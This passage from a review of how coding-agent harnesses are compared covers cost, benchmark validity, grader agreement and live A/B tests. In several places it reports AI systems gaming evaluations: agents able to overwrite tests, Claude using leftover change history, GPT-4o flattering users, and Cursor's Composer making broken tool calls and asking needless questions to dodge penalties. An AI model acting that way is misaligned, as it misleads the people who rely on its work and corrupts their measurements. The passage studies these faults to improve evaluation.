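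These preamble sizes are realistic. Liu and Han measured 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports about 12,800 for a later version of Claude Code, two thirds of it tool definitions, and 11,400 for Codex. A bare harness with only a shell tool used 240. The two studies may have split text into tokens differently, so the lower figure for Claude Code may not mean that its preamble got shorter.

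Liu and Han also calculated what each trial cost at list prices. Where the table shows two values, they come from two runs:

| Model and tasks | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 45 hardest (yuan) | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.97, 1.06 | 1.81, 2.09 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview, 45 hardest (yuan) | 2.41, 1.63 | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.86, 2.42 | 1.7, 2.0 |
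| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 hardest (yuan) | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hardest (yuan) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, other tasks (yuan) | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.143 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45 hardest (dollars) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.08 |

A minimal harness is not a reliable way to save money. In these comparisons, mini-SWE-agent was the cheapest only with Opus 5.5, where it tied with OpenCode, and it was the most expensive with HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest in two of the comparisons, but 3 to 4 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

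The formula helps explain the differences. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and Claude Code took 104, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest preamble. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the two took about the same number of steps, but Claude Code sent more tokens per step because its preamble is longer and it keeps the model's reasoning in the history. Over two runs with that model, Claude Code solved only slightly more of the 90 trials than OpenCode (41 versus 36) but spent about three times as much per success (4.28 yuan versus 1.36). Across all the models they tested, Liu and Han found no harness that consistently solved more tasks than the others.

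An elaborate harness can also take more steps than a simple one, which makes both parts of the formula larger. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text as Pi and took 2 to 7 times as many turns. Their success rates were similar, but each success cost 5 to 30 times as much with Claude Code as with Pi. About half of Claude Code's tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% of Pi's. Some users may want that extra checking even without a noticeably higher success rate.

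### What caching changes

Most of the repeated text is cached, so it costs less than new text, but the discount varies widely. Liu and Han report that, from the models' own vendors, cached text costs 28.7% of the full input price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 3.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Caching makes long histories affordable, but it doesn't necessarily change which harness costs more. If every repeated token in the example above qualifies for the discount, then at DeepSeek's rate the elaborate harness's 6.6 million tokens cost as much as 0.33 million at full price, and the minimal harness's 9.8 million cost as much as 0.46 million. Both bills fall by about 95%, but the minimal harness still costs about 40% more. In Liu and Han's real trials, the cost order of the harnesses also stayed the same when they priced each of the two models at the other vendor's rates.

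This works only if every harness gets the discount equally often. Dickson reports that 96 to 99% of input tokens got it in an earlier version of Liu and Han's study. But a harness can work poorly with the service that runs the model. *Harbor-Index*, a benchmark that compares agents by pass rate and cost, found that open models in Claude Code rarely got the discount through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers. They cost far more than the same models in another harness, Terminus-2.

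Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* shows a similar difference with Kimi K3. On successful tasks, the median share of cached input was 88.0% in Codex and 67.8% in Claude Code, and the median cost was 12 cents in Codex and 29 cents in Claude Code. Runta ran the test on its own commercial service, with only 30 trials per configuration, but the gap shows how a harness can cost more with a model or provider it fits poorly than it would with another.

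Cached tokens are also easy to miscount, because some software includes them in the input total and some reports them separately. The first version of Arjmandi's study, from August 2026, counted them twice for the neutral harness. A trial with 1,000 input tokens, of which 900 came from the cache and 50 were newly stored there, was recorded as having 1,950.

Arjmandi corrected the error in September and withdrew the original cost ratios of 2.6 and 1.8. After the correction, each solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in the neutral harness as in Anthropic's, and 1.2 times as much as in Codex. Cached input made up more than half the cost in all four combinations. The comparison with Anthropic's harness is still uncertain because 58 trials on the Anthropic account left no usage record. The ratio could be as low as 0.7 or as high as 2.3, depending on which harness the missing spending belongs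 to.

### Short and familiar tasks

Supporters of elaborate harnesses can object that a shell and a loop may be enough to fix a known bug in a popular library, but that longer or less familiar work needs more support. The objection applies to much of Liu and Han's evidence, which comes mainly from SWE-bench Verified, and at least partly to HarnessTax, which used SWE-bench Lite. However, Liu and Han included 45 tasks that developers expected to take at least an hour, and they also tested one model on spreadsheets and data analysis.

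Arjmandi's tasks were private, so familiarity with them is a less likely explanation, but a 20-minute limit excluded long work. Vats and Golev covered a range of tasks beyond bug repair, with a 15-minute limit.

METR's comparison and Agents' Last Exam are the best answers to the objection because both include long tasks outside ordinary bug repair. METR's result for Opus 4.5 supports the view most directly, since ReAct is a simple loop. ALE-Claw still compacts the history and gives the model tools for using a graphical desktop, so it is simple only compared with commercial products. Neither study covers open-ended projects such as building a whole application over several hours, where Anthropic reports that harness design has a substantial effect.

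## The view that agent tests must be validated first

Both sides of the dispute over harnesses rely on pass rates and often argue over gaps of a few points. People who build and audit benchmarks object that a faulty test can shift a score by more than that. If a grader accepts wrong answers, or agents fail a task for reasons outside their control, the gap between two harnesses may come from the test.

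### Cost and variance alongside accuracy

The demand to report cost and variance along with accuracy goes back to *AI Agents That Matter*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024). At the time, the leading agents on HumanEval used elaborate procedures to debug their code or search through alternative solutions. The team compared three of these agents with simple baselines. One baseline, "warming", calls the same model up to five times with increasing randomness and stops once the code passes the problem's example tests. Averaged over five runs, warming and the best elaborate agent did not differ significantly in accuracy. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times as much.

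Extra attempts alone can raise the accuracy of an agent that can check its answers, so a higher score is weak evidence of a better design unless the cost is also known. Variance between runs weakens that evidence too, and many of the published scores were higher than the best of Kapoor and colleagues' five runs. They suspect that researchers leave out error bars because of the expense, since a single run of SWE-agent on the full SWE-bench could cost over $8,000. HumanEval's short problems favor simple baselines, and Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and debugging help on harder ones.

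Kapoor and colleagues also warned about agents built to fit a test. STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, scored 35.8%. Its developers had written procedures for the benchmark's tasks, such as reaching a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the web address, which fails if the site changes its addresses. They wanted an agent for tasks known in advance, so the design suited their purpose, but a buyer could mistake the score for general skill at using the web. Benchmark makers can prevent this by holding back some tasks from developers. Of the 17 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, seven had no held-back set and no stated plan for one.

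### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, name two conditions that a trustworthy score has to meet:

ability being tested ⇔ success at the task ⇔ a pass from the grader

Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the agent if and only if the agent solved the task.

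A task can be invalid even when its grader works correctly. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so an agent that attempts several posting tasks in a row is likely to fail the later ones. The grader correctly finds no post, but the agent may know how to write one. A test can also overstate an agent's ability. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage on some internal tests because it examined the record of code changes left over from earlier trials. The grader is right to pass a correct repair found that way, but the pass is poor evidence of programming ability.

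*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a SWE-bench task that failed only on outcome validity, because the task was fair but the grader accepted a wrong answer. The task was to make PolyFit, a function in the charting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, handle missing data. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. In the benchmark's test, x and y are missing from the same rows, so the lengths match and the patch passes. A user whose data lacks only some x values would get the error.

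Some faults are hard to classify as failures of either task validity or outcome validity. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, some customers request things that company policy forbids, such as changes to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues present this as a failure of task validity in their main text, but in their detailed scoring they give τ-bench full marks for task validity and deduct the points under outcome validity.

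### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist for people who build or use benchmarks. They collected the benchmarks that eight large AI developers had cited between January 2024 and March 2025, added award-winning ones, and studied 17 that test agents. They combined their findings with published reports of faults, established software testing practice and their own experience.

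The ten items on task validity include stating tool versions, clearing leftover files between trials, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, and confirming that each task can be solved. The items on outcome validity depend on the grading method. A grader that searches for a phrase must handle the word "not" and must not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. Using a model as a grader requires evidence that its grades agree with people's. The thirteen items on reporting include statistical uncertainty, human results for comparison, and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

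The team applied the checklist to SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Only MLE-bench's developers had reported statistical significance. These were the largest newly measured errors:

| Benchmark | Fault | Size |
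|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% possible with no task solved |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible requests | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not their layout in memory | Correctness 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after release | One agent's score 28 points too low |
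| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable model grader | Scores 1.4 to 5.2% too high |

These figures measure different things. For SWE-Lancer and τ-bench, they are the scores an agent could get without doing the work. The do-nothing agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, beating the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o, so the test was clearly poor. But the GPT-4o agent's score was not necessarily 38 points too high, because a competent agent would pass many of the same tasks honestly. The KernelBench figure is better evidence that actual scores were distorted, since the team retested code that an AI system had already produced.

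The checklist works better as a list of things to inspect than as a measure of quality. Each item is worth one point, so SWE-Lancer scored eight out of ten on task validity even though an agent could get a perfect score by replacing the tests. Auditors can also apply an item inconsistently. Zhu and colleagues fault WebArena in their main text for not validating its model grader, but in their detailed scoring they credit WebArena's developers with measuring the grader's accuracy.

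The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a then-unfinished test of attacks on websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The grader had counted this attack as successful whenever the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, whether or not the command had run. The repairs reduced overestimation by 33 points. Zhu had also worked on CVE-Bench, so an outside team that knew the code less well might have found fewer problems.

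### Building a sound task

Anthropic recommends writing each task so that two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on whether an agent passed. The instructions should mention everything the grader checks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one folder, an agent can write a correct script and still fail. An audit of Terminal-Bench found this problem.

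Each task should also have a reference solution, a working answer that passes every grader. It proves that the task is possible and that the graders accept at least one correct answer. It does not prove that the instructions are complete, because the person who wrote the solution may know things the agent is not told. It also does not prove that the graders reject bad work. Evaluators can test this by running an agent that does nothing or by submitting a few deliberately wrong answers.

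When a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic suspects the task before the model. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, one grader rejected 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991…. Fixing such faults and using a less restrictive harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%. However, a task that no agent passes may just be hard. Deleting all such tasks leaves a benchmark of things agents can already do, so it is better to keep any in which inspection finds no fault.

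A set of tasks should also include cases where the behavior being tested should not occur. If every task rewards searching the web, developers may build an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic therefore tested Claude on questions that need a search, such as the weather, and on questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. But as the τ-bench fault shows, an agent that does nothing looks correct when the right action is to refrain. To guard against this, the grader can require some sign of understanding, such as telling the customer why the ticket cannot be changed.

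### Code, models and people as graders

Agent tests are usually graded by code when a program can check the result, for example by running tests or looking up a booking in a database. Code is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time, but it can reject a valid answer in a form the programmer did not expect. A model can grade open-ended work, such as a research report or the tone of a conversation, but it costs more than code, its grades can vary, and it also makes mistakes. In one WebArena task, the correct travel time was 63 minutes, but the model grader passed an agent that answered with a 45-minute walk and an 8-minute drive, a total of 53 minutes.

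Developers check code and model graders against expert human judgment, but human grading is slow and expensive. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three people needed a total of 86.5 hours to grade a set of AI development tasks, which would cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour. An agent graded them in two hours for $31. Anthropic advises using code where possible, models where necessary, and people mainly to check the models.

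Anthropic also prefers to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid methods that the test's designers did not foresee. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) does include steps. It breaks each task into short written notes, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and a model checks each note against the transcript. This gives partial credit, and the same grader can handle many kinds of task without access to the agent's environment. However, the grader has only the transcript and cannot inspect the final state directly.

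### Checking a model grader against people

To check a model grader, developers collect trials that they did not use to write its instructions and have people label each one as a success or a failure. Ideally, two people label every trial separately, because their agreement with each other shows how clear the criterion is. The model then grades the same trials. Suppose the counts for 100 trials look like this:

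| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge a success | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| People judge a failure | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Precision, the share of the grader's passes that were real successes, is 76/86, or 0.88. Recall, the share of real successes that the grader passed, is 76/80, or 0.95. The grader and the people agree on 86 of the 100 trials.

All three figures look good, but most of the trials were successes, and a grader that passed everything would still agree with people 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the verdicts were unrelated but kept the same totals, the expected agreement would be 0.86 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.716. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the grader achieves:

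κ = (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) = 0.51

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a closely related scale for scores that decide whether to deploy an agent. It cites a study by Gurram in which two people agreed with a kappa of 0.835. In the same study, a single GPT-4o-mini grader scored 0.567 against people, and a panel of three models scored 0.432. A simple search for the expected text scored 0.049, barely better than chance.

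The main weakness in the example is that the grader catches only 10 of the 20 failures. This share, called specificity, is 0.50, and it distorts the pass rate. If t is the true success rate, the rate that the grader reports is, on average:

reported rate = 0.95t + 0.50(1 − t) = 0.50 + 0.45t

An agent that never succeeds would score 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why an imperfect grader's raw pass rate is biased in this way, and criticizes the common practice of reporting it without a confidence interval. Developers can correct the score by solving the equation for t, but they need enough labeled failures to estimate the grader's specificity. With only 20, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.7.

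By the same equation, a real gap of 10 points between two harnesses shrinks to 4.5 if the grader has the same error rates for both. The better harness still tends to come out ahead, so the comparison can still be useful despite a flawed grader. But a grader whose error rates differ between harnesses can reverse the ranking. Suppose harness A truly succeeds on 50% of tasks and harness B on 60%, but the grader passes half of A's failures and only a fifth of B's, perhaps because A's final messages sound more confident. The reported scores would be 72.5% for A and 65% for B.

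Correcting both scores with one set of error rates would not fix this. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that such shared corrections can make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence, and showed this happening on real data from MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark. Developers who compare harnesses therefore need human labels for trials from each harness.

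### Agreement on the wrong criterion

A grader can be consistent and still be wrong. Caban's example is a grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. It will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. Repeating the check cannot expose the error, because the result is always the same. SWE-bench's test for PolyFit has the same weakness.

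Chong and colleagues run a model grader several times and take the majority verdict, which reduces random variation but does not remove mistakes the model makes consistently. Human labels don't remove them either if people follow the same faulty instructions as the model. Anthropic gives an example from METR's time-horizon tests, where agents on some tasks were told to reach a stated score but the grader required them to exceed it. Two people applying the grader's rule would agree with each other, but both would wrongly fail an agent that matched the stated score exactly.

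Finding such errors requires evidence from outside the grader. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. They ran the new tests on the reference solutions and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the reference solution, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had missed something. Reading transcripts can also reveal that a grader rejected a valid solution.

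### Do the errors multiply?

Caban argues that validity losses build up across three stages of an evaluation. The tasks may not represent the intended ability, simulated users or environments may not behave like real ones, and the grader may judge the results badly. A good grader can't make up for irrelevant tasks, and agreement about a conversation with an unrealistic customer is still agreement about the wrong conversation. Caban gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes a limit on the total:

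V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulation) × V(judgment)

With losses of 30%, 20% and 25%, the limit is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. Caban recommends independent validation before any consequential decision if the limit is 0.50 or lower, and a redesign if it is 0.30 or lower.

Caban could not calculate the total for any of the benchmarks examined. The model defines the validity of judgment as agreement between raters, but τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench each grade with a fixed rule, so there is no second rater to compare. WebArena uses a language model to grade some tasks. Caban found no published comparison of that grader with people, although Zhu and colleagues' audit is inconsistent on this point.

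The multiplication is not well justified. Caban calls it a conceptual model, not a proved result, and it assumes that the stages fail independently. The product also has no obvious meaning, because the three quantities measure different things: how far the tasks differ from an ideal set, how closely simulated results match real ones, and how well raters agree.

The product does have a clear meaning if each number is the share of trials in which that stage works properly. All three stages work in 42% of trials if they fail independently, in 70% if their failures overlap as much as possible, and in only 25% if their failures never overlap. The product is therefore not always an upper limit. Caban maintains that it is one when models from a single company handle every stage, but shared weaknesses could make the failures overlap, which can raise the actual share above the product.

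Errors can also cancel, because an unfairly hard task lowers the score and a grader that is too lenient raises it. If each stage independently reversed a pass-or-fail result at the rates above, the final verdict would be right in 56% of trials, including those where two reversals restored the correct result.

Some of Caban's inputs to the model are weak too. Caban gives SWE-bench a task validity of 0.59 because better grading changed 41% of leaderboard entries. According to Yu and colleagues, the figure is 41% for SWE-bench Lite and 24.4% for Verified; Zhu and colleagues had swapped the two in an appendix. The share of leaderboard entries that changed also doesn't measure the share of faulty tasks. Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 5.2% of Verified tasks, which would give a validity of 0.95, although they also found errors in how the benchmark read test results for over half the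 tasks. For τ-bench's retail tasks, Caban uses the 38% do-nothing rate from the airline tasks. The retail rate is 6%, which would raise the validity from 0.62 to 0.94.

Caban's survey of published work is firmer evidence that evaluators neglect the judgment stage. Of 55 papers, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Five of those 26 had no ratings to check, which leaves 21 of 50. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Without a chance-corrected measure, a paper's readers cannot tell whether its grader recognizes success or just passes most attempts.

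## The view that real use is the decisive test

A benchmark can have clear tasks and accurate graders and still test work that few users ask for. Some companies that run coding agents therefore argue that prepared tasks only approximate real requests, and that live experiments, called A/B tests, should decide whether a new harness is better. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives some users the current version (the control) and others the changed one (the treatment), then compares the results. The main proponents, Cursor and GitHub, sell coding agents and choose which results to publish.

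Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, argues that public benchmarks focus on fixing bugs or on puzzles that developers rarely give an agent, such as finding the best chess move. Their graders often accept only a narrow set of solutions, although most real requests allow several. Tasks taken from public code also end up in training data. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores partly because leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory.

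GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a fault that offline tests missed. GitHub used its terminal agent, Copilot CLI, to cut the instructions for launching helper agents by about half. A live experiment then showed that the new text had turned cautious advice about parallel work into a strict rule, so independent helpers ran one after another. GitHub stopped the experiment, wrote an offline test that could catch the fault, and replaced the rule with one sentence.

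### Cursor's two stages

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. In posts from March and April 2026, its engineers describe testing changes first on a private benchmark, CursorBench, and then on users.

CursorBench tasks come from the Cursor sessions of the company's own engineers. The tool Cursor Blame traces committed code (code saved to a project's permanent history) back to the request that produced it, pairing a real request with a solution that a developer accepted. Cursor replaces tasks every few months and keeps the task descriptions as short as real requests. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional interview with a Cursor engineer, mentions one task that is just an error report and the word "fix", and another in which the user blames the wrong part of the program.

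Jain reports that CursorBench rankings follow Cursor's live results more closely than public benchmarks do. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) also links benchmark scores to real users' experience. However, CursorBench starts from committed code, so it probably leaves out many requests that the agent handled so badly that the user gave up. Cursor also uses agents to grade these ambiguous tasks, and such graders make errors.

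The second stage is an A/B test of two or more versions of the harness. Heule and Katz describe one such test in *Continually improving our agent harness*. They tried a more expensive model for summarising the agent's history, but dropped it because it made a negligible difference to quality.

An earlier test measured the value of semantic search, which finds code by its meaning instead of its exact words. Two groups of users had the same model, but only one had the tool. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain report that the tool raised the retention of agent-written code by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. Users without it sent 2.2% more follow-ups showing dissatisfaction.

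Cursor has since removed the index that this search relied on. According to a reply in the company forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, agents now use a fast exact-text search that should work as well or better for almost all users. A result from real use can therefore go out of date as quickly as a benchmark score.

### What the live measures can miss

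Cursor's "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's code after a fixed time. A low rate suggests that users had to repair or replace the work. But people also replace good code when their plans change, and they keep bad code that nobody has checked.

The rate also depends on how the company counts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit, or 65.4% if code that the agents themselves rewrote is left out.

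Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, found that such choices can reverse a comparison. They followed code from people and agents after projects had accepted it. One contribution held 41.7% of the lines from Devin, an autonomous coding agent. Devin's code was modified at 0.90 times the rate of human code when each line counted equally, but at 1.19 times the rate when each contribution counted equally. Tracking lines by position instead of identity roughly doubled the recorded modifications, and 18.8% of content changes affected only spacing. Random assignment makes the two groups in an A/B test more comparable than Devin's projects and people's projects were, but a few huge edits can still dominate the result.

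Cursor also has a language model read users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz treat it as a strong sign of success when a user moves on to the next feature, and as a reliable sign of failure when a user pastes in an error report. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) tested a similar method on prompts from 372 Google developers. The method found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, whereas users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 0.6%. The model's labels matched human labels in 75% of a sample.

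Nam and colleagues had to correct for pasted error messages, which the model often misread as complaints. An error report may mean that the agent's code failed, or it may be the next problem the user wants solved. A lack of complaints is also ambiguous, because a user who has given up sends none.

Latency, the time a user waits, is easier to measure, but an agent can reduce it by skipping useful checks. Faster responses can also increase use without improving the work. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) describes replacing repeated web requests with a connection that stays open. The median time to complete a turn fell by 12 to 14%, and the number of active users rose by 1.3 to 2.2%, depending on the model. The change affected how messages travelled, so the extra use is poor evidence of better code.

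Token counts can be misleading if a company measures too small a part of the job. GitHub tried a tool that shortened the output of commands, but the agent sometimes reopened the original output or reran the command to recover missing details. Each output was shorter, yet the average task used more tokens and took longer. The size of a real saving also depends on the unit of measurement. After Caldwell and U let Anthropic's models load tool descriptions only as needed, median token use fell by 11% per turn and 18% per user.

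The tool-error rate is the share of tool calls that fail. Cursor treats every unexplained error as a bug in its harness. It sorts expected errors by cause, such as a wrong argument or an outage at a supplier, and compares their rate with the usual one for that tool and model. A rise can reveal a fault quickly, but a low rate doesn't mean the agent made the right calls.

### How an A/B test of a harness works

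The company first chooses what to randomise. If it randomised individual requests, the same user would use both harnesses, and work done in one could affect the next request in the other. Most online experiments therefore randomise by user and keep each user in one group. For business products, the company may have to randomise by organisation, because colleagues under one contract must have the same features, as *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) explains.

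Before the test starts, the company should choose a main measure, which decides whether the change is an improvement, and guardrail measures, which must not get noticeably worse. GitHub tested a change that made Copilot CLI more selective about using helper agents, first with offline checks, then on staff, and then on the public. Tool failures per session fell by 23%, waits in the slowest 5% of sessions fell by 5%, and GitHub found no regression in its guardrail measures of quality. It did not name those measures or publish their margins of error, so readers cannot tell how large a loss the test could have missed. Tool failures per session can also fall simply because the agent makes fewer calls.

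The main measure depends on what the company wants. Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service, tested a new agent system on 1.98 million visitors and judged it by views of product pages. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports that these views rose 0.91% per visitor. That matters to a shop, but it doesn't establish that the agent's answers were more accurate. The two groups also used different complete systems, so the test can't show that the harness alone caused the gain.

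A test should normally cover whole weeks, since people work differently on different days. It may need to run longer if users are still learning. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft test that replaced a link to Outlook.com with a button for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, apparently because confused users expected the old link, and the effect shrank day by day. Microsoft stopped the test early. A benefit can also grow as people get used to a change. Users of a coding agent may need time to learn what to ask of a new harness, so results from the first week can understate or overstate its value.

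Users who switch models during a conversation complicate the comparison further. Cursor gives each model its own prompts and tools, so these users also change harness. The new model works from a history that another model produced, and its first turn costs more because the cache no longer applies. In a test of two harness versions, if one makes users switch more often, comparing only those who stayed with one model would be misleading, because the remaining users in the two groups would no longer be alike. It is safer to compare all users by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they switched.

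### How many users a test needs

Suppose the current keep rate is 60% and Cursor wants to detect a change of one point. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule for the number of independent observations needed in each group:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here σ² is the variance of one observation and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. An edit is either kept or not, so σ² = 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and n = 16 × 0.24/0.01² = 38,400 edits per group. If each user makes 20 edits, that is 1,920 users per group.

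This figure is too low, because edits by the same user are not independent. Some people keep nearly everything and others rewrite most of it. Let N be the number of edits a user receives and S the number the user keeps, with averages μ_N and μ_S. The number of users needed in each group is then:

k ≈ 16h/δ²

h = (σ_S² − 2rσ_SN + r²σ_N²)/μ_N², where r = μ_S/μ_N

The terms σ_S² and σ_N² are the variances of S and N across users, and σ_SN is their covariance. If every user makes the same number of edits, h is simply the variance of users' individual keep rates. Suppose users' underlying keep rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 edits each, chance adds some further variation:

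h = 0.15² + (0.24 − 0.15²)/20 ≈ 0.0334

The test now needs about 5,300 users per group, nearly three times the first estimate. Even with unlimited edits from each user, it would still need 3,600 per group by this calculation, because the differences between people remain. Zhou and colleagues describe a real test at Apple that would have lasted one week under the simple rule and was extended to four under the corrected rule.

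Detecting small effects takes far more users. If the 0.3% gain from semantic search means 0.3 points, detecting it under the same assumptions would take about 59,000 users per group, while detecting the 2.6% gain on large projects would take only about 790. Including requests that don't need semantic search dilutes the measured effect. A company can therefore save a lot of time by testing a change on the users it is meant to help, provided it selects them by something known before the test, such as project size.

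### What users accept and what is correct

A live request usually has no reference answer, so an A/B test can show which harness led users to keep more code, but not how often either harness was right. Jain addresses this by looking for consistent movement across several measures instead of maximising one. This helps when the measures have different weaknesses, but keep rate and inferred satisfaction both depend on users noticing mistakes.

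Keep rates also take time to measure, since the company has to wait to see which changes users keep. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer jobs, but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

These measures also raise privacy concerns, because they require a company to follow users' code and read their messages. Baumann and colleagues used only public projects whose developers had opted in, and removed personal details and passwords before releasing the data. A company studying private code needs similar care even if it never publishes anything.

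Live tests also expose people to bad versions. Testing on staff first and then on a small share of users limits the harm, but it didn't prevent OpenAI's error in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. Offline tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. It has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when A/B results are good.

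The risk grows when a company trains a model directly on users' reactions, as Cursor does with its own model, Composer. In an A/B test of a version trained this way, edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. But the training also rewarded Composer for avoiding penalties without improving its work. At one point, it made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples. Later, it asked needless questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written.

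Cursor fixed both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people who need working code are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. This is a good reply for faults that users can see, such as an agent that stops editing, but a weaker one for hidden faults. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote virtually everything they committed, compared with 55.9% where they shared the writing. Yet a security scanner flagged about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the first kind of session. Users may have kept more code partly because they checked it less. A company could catch more of these hidden faults by running the same scanner on code from both groups in an A/B test, since the scanner doesn't depend on what users notice.

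## Does changing the harness matter more than running the agent again?

People who credit the harness for an agent's performance and people who prefer a simple harness both cite score differences between harnesses, but most of those differences come from running each harness once. An agent's score also varies when the same model attempts the same tasks again in the same harness, so these comparisons need reruns as a control. If reruns routinely differ by three points, a three-point lead for one harness may be luck.

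### Why identical runs differ

A model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt produces the same text every time.

In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial model services give varying output even at temperature 0. The main reason, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, is that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load. A different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, the totals differ very slightly, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one is chosen.

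One different token can change the rest of an agent's run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from a Django task in which the agent had to let programmers loop over the pages of a Paginator object. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The run that searched a single file put its code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole folder, read more of the code and passed.

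### How far a score moves by chance

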